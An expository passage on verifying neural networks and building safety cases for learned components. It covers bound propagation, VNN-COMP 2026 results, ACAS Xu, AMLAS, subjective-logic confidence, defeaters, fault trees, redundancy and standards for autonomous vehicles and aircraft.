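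The simplest method is interval bound propagation. As Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain, it starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and calculates the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. Here x lies between 0.78 and 0.82, and y between 0.48 and 0.52. The difference x − y is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest, so h₁ is at least 0.78 − 0.52 = 0.26. The sum x + y − 1 is smallest when both are smallest, so h₃ is at least 0.78 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.26. Therefore

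s ≥ 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.02.

This is positive, so the property holds for every image in the box. The table shows what happens in larger boxes.

| ε | Limits for h₁ and for h₃ | Interval limits for s | True range of s | Is the network robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.14 | yes, and the bound proves it |
| 0.04 | 0.22 to 0.38 | −0.06 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.18 | yes, but the bound cannot prove it |
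| 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.42 | −0.14 to 0.34 | −0.02 to 0.22 | no |

For ε = 0.04, the interval method gives a lower limit of −0.06 for s, but no image in the box gives less than 0.02. The lower limit for h₁ assumes that y is 0.54 and the lower limit for h₃ assumes that y is 0.46, but no image has both values. Both neurons are on throughout the box, so s = (x − y) + (x + y − 1) − 0.5 = 2x − 1.5, and y cancels out. The interval method misses this cancellation because it adds only the neurons' limits, without tracking that both neurons depend on y.

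Interval bounds never miss a violation, but they can't distinguish the second row from the third. The third row has a real counterexample at x = 0.74 and y = 0.5, where s = −0.02. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser with every layer.

Linear bound propagation stores a linear formula in the inputs for each neuron instead of two numbers. For ε = 0.04, it would keep x − y and x + y − 1, so y would cancel, proving that s is at least 0.02. According to Wicker and colleagues, linear bounds approximate the network more closely but take more computation.

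### Exact methods and their cost

Neurons that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others are harder to handle. Test A had x = 0.9 and y = 0.2. If ε is 0.1, x − y stays between 0.5 and 0.9, so h₁ is always on, but x + y − 1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. The interval method gives a lower limit of 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for s. Since s has to be positive, this limit is not enough.

An exact method can consider the two cases separately. If h₃ is off, then s = x − y − 0.5 and x + y is at most 1, so the smallest value of s is 0.1, at x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. If h₃ is on, then s = 2x − 1.5, and the smallest value is again 0.1. The network is therefore robust. Each case contains only linear formulas, so linear programming can find the minimum quickly.

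Mixed-integer programming puts both cases into a single problem. Let u stand for x + y − 1, and let a be a variable that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≥ u, h₃ ≤ 0.3a, h₃ ≤ u + 0.1(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h₃ to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces it to equal u. The solver then minimises s over x, y and a. Constraint solvers instead search for an input that violates the property. They set neurons to on or off one at a time. When a combination leads to a contradiction, they record the reason so that they can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

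Branch and bound combines exact search with bounds that are quick to compute. The program first bounds the output over the whole region. If that doesn't settle the question, it splits the region and bounds each part. It can split by fixing a neuron as on or off, or by dividing the range of an input. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. For test D with ε = 0.04, dividing the range of y into eight strips is enough to prove the property, because the interval method gives a lower limit of 0.01 in each strip.

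Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons have about a million combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* that constraint-based methods could handle only networks with hundreds of neurons. Better bounds have since let programs skip most combinations. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

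A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns logic puzzles into networks, which illustrates the difficulty. For example, a puzzle might include the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) is 1 if the condition is false and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such neurons for hundreds of conditions and use other neurons to reject inputs between 0 and 1. A program that can decide whether any input satisfies all the conditions can therefore solve the puzzle, and computer scientists know no fast general method for solving such puzzles.

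### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known success involves 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the states of the aircraft, and its five outputs each correspond to a turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

Because each input is a physical quantity, engineers can write down what the network should do. For example, they can require that it never advises staying on course when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Limits on distance, angles and speeds define a box that contains every encounter of this kind, including those nobody has recorded or simulated.

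In 2017, researchers published ten such properties with Reluplex, an early constraint solver for networks. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs decided all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

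A failed attempt at a proof is still useful if it produces a counterexample, because the engineers then know exactly which encounter to examine. The proofs assume that the sensors report the encounter correctly and that the ten properties describe what matters for safety. They also cover only one advisory at a time, and a series of individually reasonable advisories could still cause a collision. To rule that out, the verification has to include the motion of the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues describe 12 smaller control problems that include the system's motion and require properties to hold for every state within fixed limits. The best programs proved six of them and refuted six.

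Engineers can also write partial specifications for some components with more inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that use up to 800 sensor values to estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to change in the expected direction when certain readings change, and another requires it to stay within a given range when the inputs are within given ranges. Seven programs decided all 62 checks, proving 45 and refuting 17.

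### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, each problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182. Almost a third of the problems involve very small networks that classify sentences, and the program solved 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

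| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

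The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. The program proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but those properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Very small changes are easier to handle because they leave most neurons firmly on or off. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their formulas contain more complicated functions than max(0, u).

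These shares do not show how often verification would succeed on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the researchers who proposed the problems left out images that a simple bound could verify. For the transformers, they also left out images for which a search found a counterexample.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for verification. Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracy of six networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program can prove local robustness. For small photographs and changes of up to two levels out of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A version trained for changes of up to eight levels reached 57.19% and 35.49%, so the stronger guarantee came with many more ordinary errors. Across all six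 networks, the program failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

### Errors in the proofs

Verification programs also contain errors, and the organisers rarely know the right answers in advance. If two programs disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the program claiming it supplies an input that violates the property. A false proof therefore counts as correct if no program finds a counterexample.

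Eight of the 13 programs received penalties, for 1,135 answers in total. The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so it does not show how many proofs were false. Agate, an unfinished program, received 955 of the penalties, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The winner had one penalty. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant create it in two months.

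The vision transformer results show how a doubtful claim can go unchallenged. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other program reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the set contains few, if any, problems with known counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound programs. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets.

Problems with known answers provide a better check. The competition includes 100 such logic puzzles, and four programs solved them all without a penalty. Another set contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard to find. The organisers eventually want to require each program to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

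A correct proof about a network's formula may not apply to the network running on the vehicle's processor, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic and processors round every result. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495. Rounding is unlikely to affect a proof with a comfortable margin, but a proof with a tiny margin holds only if the method accounts for the rounding on the processor that will run the network.

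### The missing specification for images

With better verification programs, a pedestrian detector would still lack a specification. "A pedestrian is ahead" does not translate into limits on pixel values the way "an aircraft is close ahead" translates into limits on the inputs of ACAS Xu.

Engineers therefore start with labelled images and prove local robustness in a small box around each one. The next image from a moving car's camera will almost certainly lie outside all of these boxes, because changes in the view, light and sensor noise shift many pixels by more than two levels. The proofs do not cover such an image. If the collection contains no images of wheelchair users, there will be no box around one, however many proofs the engineers complete.

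Certified accuracy on a test set, like ordinary accuracy, gives only inductive evidence about new inputs. A figure of 66.04% suggests that a program could also prove robustness for about two thirds of new images from the same source. The proofs also rule out one kind of failure near the tested images, where small changes can otherwise cause errors.

### Specifications for changes in the scene

Describing a change in the scene, instead of independent changes to the pixels, can cover more realistic variation. In the toy network, suppose a change in lighting adds the same amount b to both brightness values of test A, giving x = 0.9 + b and y = 0.2 + b. The difference x − y stays at 0.7, so s is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for every possible b, and the network still reports an obstacle under any uniform change in lighting. But if the two values can change independently by 0.15, x = 0.75 and y =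 0.35 give s = 0, and the network no longer reports an obstacle.

This proof covers a much larger change because it is limited to images along a line. It applies to real lighting only if the lighting changes by the same amount everywhere, which is not true of shadows or glare.

Proving that a network tolerates camera movement requires a model of the scene. In one set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues, researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms to calculate what a camera would see as it moved forwards or turned. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel and asked whether the network would recognise the object in every image within those limits. The best programs proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. The movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A train at 120 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre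 in less than a millionth of a second. The pixel limits also include images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be unrealistic. A proof still holds for the modelled movement if the scan is accurate.

Researchers have also used generative models, networks that produce images, as specifications. They connect the generator to the component and verify the two as one network, whose inputs are a few numbers that control the scene. In one set of problems, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance. The property requires the component's estimate of that distance to stay close to the chosen value. The combined network has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, so setting a range for each covers pictures that differ in many pixels. The best programs proved eight of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one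 undecided. In another set, the generator slants handwritten digits, and six programs decided all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting eight.

Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce from the stated range of inputs. It applies to real driving only if real images resemble the generated ones closely enough. The generator is also a learned component, trained on a finite collection of data. If it never produces a snow-covered vehicle, the proof does not cover one. Showing that the generator is faithful requires comparing its output with real images, which again means sampling.

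Specifications for language have a similar weakness. The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Their designers generated variations of each sentence, used a separate language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which is a much larger network than the classifier.

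Aircraft that steer by camera may be a more favourable case, because airports are marked and surveyed. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator creates the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine programs decided all 60 problems, proving 59 and refuting one. The proofs show that the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model in each region. Engineers can then use the linear model to analyse how the aircraft moves. The claim that the aircraft stays on the taxiway is separate, and also depends on the model of its motion.

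For a landing, geometry could provide even more of the specification. A runway has a known shape and position, so an engineer can calculate where its corners should appear in the image for any position and attitude of the aircraft. The calculation gives the correct output even for positions where nobody has taken a picture. To prove that a network produces that output, the engineer would still have to describe how rain, glare, worn paint and other aircraft can change the image.

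## Combining several kinds of weak evidence in a safety case

A proof could cover a range of approach angles for a network that guides an aircraft to a runway, but only tests can show how the network performs in real glare and with worn paint. Neither alone would justify using the network. Many safety engineers therefore try to combine evidence so that each piece makes up for a weakness in another, and they explain their reasoning in a safety case.

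A safety case is usually organized as a tree, with a main claim at the top, such as that a pedestrian detector is acceptably safe in a particular car. The narrower claims below it should together establish the main claim, and the test reports, proofs and records at the bottom support the narrowest claims.

### Four categories of evidence

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) groups the evidence into four categories by where it bears on the causes of a failure. Engineers can estimate how often failures occur, look for the weaknesses behind them, try to prevent those weaknesses during development, or limit their effects in operation.

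| Category | Possible evidence for a pedestrian detector | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct failure estimates | Share of pedestrians missed in a random sample | The sample may not match the roads |
| Tests for specific weaknesses | Results with added noise, blur or rain | Engineers test only for weaknesses they have thought of |
| Design-time controls | Records showing which conditions the training data cover | Better data may not prevent the failures that matter |
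| Operation-time controls | Share of unfamiliar images that a runtime monitor rejects | The monitor may accept images the detector gets wrong |

Even a direct estimate involves choices. Testers count a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlaps the true box by more than some threshold, so a lower threshold gives a better score for the same detector. In the test report, they have to justify the threshold and state which misses matter for safety.

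Tests for specific weaknesses help show how far the direct estimate applies. If a slight blur raises the miss rate from 1.3% to 6%, an engineer can infer little from the lower figure about a car with a dirty lens.

Evidence about design-time controls is often qualitative. A developer might plot detection quality against the height of pedestrians in the image, find that the detector does badly on a few tall figures, and discover that they are cyclists. The developer can easily document that the training data now include more cyclists, but needs a new test to find out whether the detector misses fewer of them.

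*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* argues that research on safety metrics improves individual properties of a model without making clear whether this leads to acceptable safety. It predicts that no single set of methods will suit every case, and recommends that researchers who propose a method show that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures.

### The AMLAS method

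Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a procedure for building a safety case while the component is being developed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, with blanks for the details of the component. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing claims, evidence and assumptions as a tree. The paper's main example is a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

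In the first stage, scoping, engineers set out what the component must do in its vehicle and surroundings. They decide how many missed signs they can tolerate, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then account for how many signs the car will meet, how fast it travels, how well it brakes and how many images it records of each sign. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of images, and must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

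At 50 km/h, a car's camera recording 30 images a second takes about 170 images over those 80 metres, so missing the sign in a few of them is acceptable. But if engineers calculate the 95% over all images together, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in all of its images could still pass.

In the second stage, the engineers turn these requirements into quantities they can measure on a network. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The network must also keep this score at the stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The score measures overlap in the image, not metres on the road, so the engineers must use expert review or simulation to show that meeting the threshold also satisfies the original requirements. *Relating System Safety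 and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that earlier automotive work gave limited guidance on how to derive such metrics and their values from safety objectives. Paterson and colleagues do not derive their 0.90 threshold either.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Images recorded in Germany, for instance, may include signs that do not exist on British roads, and someone has to remove them. Completeness means covering every viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage, give 1,728 combinations before the engineers exclude impossible ones. The data set in the example has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

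In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices, and compare the candidates on internal test data. If several meet the requirements, the developers choose the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms. If they train 50 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, part of its lead may be due to luck.

For its fifth stage, verification, AMLAS requires data that the developers have never used and that are collected and managed independently of them. The data must be accurate and relevant to the operating environment, but need not be balanced or complete. Testers should gather them with an "adversarial mindset" and include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. A good result on such data is reassuring, but a claim about the failure rate also needs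 a random sample from the operational profile.

Testers can also increase the fog step by step until the network no longer meets its requirement. In Paterson and colleagues' illustration, the network fails at 0.5 on their fog scale, so if the engineers expect less fog than that in normal operation, they can argue that the network is robust enough. If they use a mathematical proof, they have to argue separately that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement.

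The sixth stage checks that the component still meets its requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

The York researchers report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, car and aerospace projects. AMLAS is mainly intended for components such as image classifiers, not for large language models. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that producing the evidence is complex and expensive, that engineers have few tools for it, and that the method covers development more fully than components that keep learning in use. Many of the template claims use the word "sufficient", as in "the test data used is sufficient", and engineers must decide for themselves how much evidence this takes.

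### From test counts to belief

Some researchers try to settle such questions by calculating how much confidence the evidence supports. One approach uses subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic that keeps uncertainty separate from evidence against a claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, represent each claim by three numbers that add up to 1, namely belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

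b = r / (r + s + W)
d = s / (r + s + W)
u = W / (r + s + W).

The constant W, usually 2, determines how quickly uncertainty falls as observations accumulate. After 998 passed tests and no failures, the belief is 998/1,000 = 0.998, the disbelief is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.002.

These values assume that the tests are representative. Subjective logic can allow for doubt about this through trust discounting, which multiplies belief and disbelief by a degree of trust t and adds the remainder to the uncertainty:

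b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t × (b + d).

With a trust of 0.8, the belief falls to 0.798 and the uncertainty rises to 0.202, about a hundred times its original value.

| Passed tests, no failures | Belief before discount | Belief with trust of 0.8 | Belief with trust of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.98 | 0.784 | 0.931 |
| 998 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.948 |
| 9,998 | 0.9998 | 0.7998 | 0.9498 |
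| 99,998 | 0.99998 | 0.79998 | 0.94998 |

Running a hundred times as many tests raises the belief from 0.798 to just under 0.800, whereas better grounds for trusting the test set could raise it to 0.948. The result therefore depends mostly on the discount, which engineers have to estimate by judgement. Still, the calculation shows that after the first few hundred tests, checking where the images came from is more useful than collecting more from the same source.

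The belief is also easy to misread. It is close to the share of tests passed, which differs from the probability that the component meets a given limit. Each set of values in subjective logic corresponds to a probability distribution for the true pass rate. For 998 passed tests and a neutral starting assumption, the probability that the failure rate is below p is

1 − (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹.

This gives 95% for a limit of 3 in 1,000, 63% for 1 in 1,000, and less than 10% for 1 in 10,000. The tests would give very little support to a safety case that requires the strictest limit, even though the belief is 0.998 before any discount.

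### Combining and updating beliefs

To calculate confidence in the top claim, Herd and colleagues assign values to the links between claims as well as to the evidence, because an accurate test report may still support the claim above it poorly. They combine the values with a version of logical AND when a claim needs all the claims below it to be true, a version of OR when any one would be enough, and a third operation, called fusion, when several sources support the same claim.

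Their example has three pieces of evidence, each separated from the top claim by three links. For each link, they give the upper claim a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the lower claim is true, and assume the upper claim is false if the lower one is.

| Evidence | Belief in top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
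| Perfect | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Even with perfect evidence, the belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because the links add uncertainty. Herd and colleagues chose 0.95 for illustration, so the final figure depends on an unmeasured value. The example still shows why engineers should examine the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim as closely as the evidence itself.

Combining evidence can also count the same data twice. Suppose an engineer calculates two metrics from the same 998 images and fuses them as if they came from independent sources. The formula then treats them as 1,996 observations and halves the uncertainty, although the engineer has added no new images. Herd and colleagues provide a different kind of fusion for dependent sources, but concede that their calculations assume independence elsewhere. They also concede that real safety cases often violate this assumption,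 for example when several metrics use the same data set or model.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) extends the approach to components already in operation. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty to reflect doubt about the quality of the data set.

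In a driving simulator, a program checks the detector in groups of ten images. It records a violation when the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in an image. A group with no violations gives a belief of 10/12 = 0.83, and a group with three gives 7/12 = 0.58.

Adding the counts from a group with three violations to the 2,440 earlier results would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The researchers wanted a faster warning, so they added an operation that immediately moves belief to disbelief when violations occur. In their simulations, belief in the detector dropped after violations and recovered slowly. In a short night scene, considerable uncertainty remained because the program had collected too little evidence.

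Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that, with the penalty, the result no longer follows from ordinary Bayesian updating. The result is better suited to alerting engineers than to estimating a failure rate. Herd and Heinemann also assume that successive groups of images are independent, and they rely on the simulator for the true positions of the cones. On a real road, engineers would need another way to find out which cones the detector had missed.

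### Whether calculated confidence is trustworthy

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined earlier methods of this kind, twelve in all according to Rushby (2017). Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when safety engineers used it. Proponents usually presented an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer, and did not test the method through controlled experiments or studies of past cases.

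The criticism also applies to the 2026 papers. Herd and colleagues chose the values in their example, and Herd and Heinemann showed how their numbers respond to simulated violations. Neither paper checks whether systems with a higher calculated belief have fewer failures in service. Researchers could check this by calculating the belief for old safety cases from the evidence available at the time, then comparing it with the systems' known failure records. They would need many systems, because serious failures are rare.

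A more modest calculation adds up the doubts. If a claim depends on ten others and the engineers give each a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the doubts are related. Multiplying the ten 99% confidences gives almost the same chance, 9.6%, but is valid only if the claims are independent. NCC Group (2024), whose Adelard unit specialises in safety cases, includes a conservative sum of doubts in its approach, and says that such numbers are for exploring assessments and trade-offs, not for reaching a verdict. The sum can show which claim contributes most to the total doubt, but it omits any doubt that no one has listed.

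### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, therefore concentrates on finding doubts that the safety case has left out. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask engineers to explain in ordinary language why a system has the properties they claim for it, and then to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who have spent months building a safety case tend to notice evidence in its favour.

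In their templates for safety cases, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Suppose the claim is that a detector finds pedestrians at night. A test in which it misses people in dark coats rebuts the claim. Learning that all the night images come from one brightly lit city centre undercuts it, because the tests then give no reason to think the detector does equally well on dark country roads, although it might.

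Engineers can apply the same method to the 998 passed tests:

| Possible defeater | How engineers could investigate it |
|---|---|
| The developers used some of the images in training | Search the training data for copies and near-copies |
| The images come from only a few drives | Count separate drives, and test on new ones |
| The labels are wrong | Have a second person label a random sample |
| The test camera differs from the car's camera | Repeat part of the test with the car's camera |
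| Some kinds of road are missing | Compare the images with the stated ODD |

If an investigation confirms a defeater, the engineers have to change the component, collect more evidence or make a weaker claim. If it does not, they add the result to the safety case. They can also openly accept a defeater as a remaining risk. With a list of defeaters, the engineers can decide what to do about each doubt, which is harder when a discount of 0.8 combines them all in one number.

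Assurance 2.0 also allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Engineers can make a claim more precise, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate a value, or support it directly with evidence. They must justify each step with a side claim. For example, if they divide a claim about the detector into claims about day and night, they must explain in the side claim why these also cover dusk. As far as possible, the argument should be deductive, so that the top claim follows if all the claims below it are true. The uncertainty is then mainly in the evidence and the side claims, where reviewers can examine it.

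The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn, which the two researchers call indefeasible. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses a reasoning program to help check such arguments, also recommends writing counter-cases, which argue against the claim. It argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise call calculating confidence from defeaters "very much a research topic", and say that in many situations engineers deal with the defeaters until they judge that none remains a significant source of doubt.

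That judgement depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Bloomfield and colleagues invited outside experts to two workshops to look for defeaters in their templates, which can reveal assumptions the original team takes for granted. Chen and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a safety case covers everything relevant. They propose dividing a vehicle's development into phases and examining the people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment in each. Such a checklist makes omissions less likely, but it might not have prompted anyone to think of white vehicles on snow. For a learned component, the search for defeaters therefore has the same limitation as the search for triggering conditions. It can produce a convincing response to every known objection without establishing how many are still unknown.

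### Fault trees with a learned component

A conventional fault tree does little to explain why a network fails, but engineers can still use one to calculate how reliable the network must be. Dong and colleagues do this for the underwater vehicle whose object detector they assessed. The vehicle must keep a safe distance from the pipes and other equipment it inspects.

Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines the connections between parts of the system and asks what would happen if the data were, for example, late, wrong or missing. If the detector reports the wrong kind of object to the navigation software, the vehicle could navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment or collide with it. Possible safeguards include acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain.

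Dong and colleagues then trace the chain of events from each cause to its consequences and join the chains with AND and OR gates. The top event is the loss of a safe distance, and misclassification by the detector is one of the basic events. They calculate the probability of the top event in the usual way, but also work backwards, dividing a tolerable probability for that event among the components.

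Suppose the operator tolerates a loss of safe distance on one mission in 10,000, and causes unrelated to the detector account for 0.4 in 10,000. That leaves 0.6 in 10,000 for missions on which the detector fails and the sonar also gives no warning. If the sonar fails on one mission in 100 whatever the detector does, the detector may fail on at most

0.00006 / 0.01 = 0.006, or 0.6% of missions.

If the sonar instead gives no warning on one in ten of the missions on which the detector fails, the detector's limit drops to 0.06%. The engineers must then convert this into a limit per image, which depends on how many images the vehicle takes and whether the detector's errors cluster. Dong and colleagues use their cell-based reliability model to check a detector's failure rate per image. If the rate is too high, the developers retrain the network or change other parts of the vehicle.

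The tree sets the target, and other evidence has to show that the network meets it. Someone must also decide what is tolerable for the whole system. Dong and colleagues mention several principles for this, including one from French railway law that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest comparing it with human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles. They found that historical data on human performance may be lacking, and they urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

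### Redundant channels and shared errors

A second channel, such as another detector, can make a strict target seem easy to reach. How much it helps depends on how many errors the two detectors share. Let p be the miss rate of each detector, again 1 in 1,000, and c the share of its misses that have a cause affecting both. If the remaining misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss a pedestrian is approximately

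cp + [(1 − c)p]².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times as often |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | about 100 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 times |

Even if only one miss in 1,000 has a common cause, the probability that both detectors miss doubles. If 10% of misses have a common cause, those account for more than 99% of the joint misses, so reducing each detector's other errors barely lowers the joint miss rate. Adding a third detector with the same shared weakness would not help much either.

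Testers can estimate the share of one detector's misses that the other also makes by running both on the same images. Among 100,000 labelled pedestrians, one detector would miss about 100. If the other misses ten of those, the share is roughly 10%, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If the other misses none of them, the testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 3%. The probability of a joint miss could then still be 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the figure for independent errors. Redundancy can improve safety, but showing directly that both detectors fail together less than once in a million times would take about 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss, as many as it would take to show the same failure rate for a single detector.

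This result applies to one pair of detectors under the conditions of the test. Training the detectors on separately collected data makes a shared gap less likely, and combining a camera with radar or sonar removes some common causes of failure, such as glare. But two different sensors may still depend on the same power supply, clock or map. If their test sets lack the same kind of scene, a weakness they share in such scenes will not appear in the results.

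### What the standards require

Road-vehicle standards provide a framework for these arguments but leave much of the judgement to developers. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunctions such as hardware faults and programming errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when every part works as designed. Developers who follow it define acceptance criteria for such hazards, but it sets no single acceptable failure rate for all learned components. A test result can help show that a vehicle meets its criteria, provided the developers justify both the criteria and the test.

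ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers have to identify hazards related to the AI component's behaviour, define its boundaries and interfaces, validate the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitor the component in operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. A technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence.

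Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that conformity with standards could hardly justify a car controlled by a single end-to-end AI system, because the technology lacked validated standards and guidance. Other standards center on the safety case. Herd and Heinemann explain that under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports all its claims. UL 4600 also introduced safety performance indicators, the kind of measurement Herd and Heinemann use to update confidence in the cone detector.

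Aviation has traditionally relied more on prescribed activities. Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software in DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard for airborne software, and 33 of them require independent checking. For the lowest of the four levels he lists, he counts 26 objectives, five of which require independent checking. He asks how much confidence is lost at the lower levels, and sees this as a reason to try to measure confidence. Learned components make the question harder because some familiar activities, such as measuring code coverage, show little about a network's behaviour. A manufacturer can complete all these activities and still lack evidence that the network will recognise a runway in the rain.

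## Limiting what the component may do at run time

If engineers cannot show that a network recognises a runway in the rain, they can stop the aircraft from relying on it when it rains. If an onboard filter picks out doubtful images as they arrive and the aircraft can continue safely without the network, engineers do not need to predict the network's answer to every untested image. Sahu and Carlan include such a filter in their process because many inputs remain untested however much data engineers add.

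A runtime monitor checks the component's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation, and can reject an answer or trigger a fallback, such as braking or alerting the driver.

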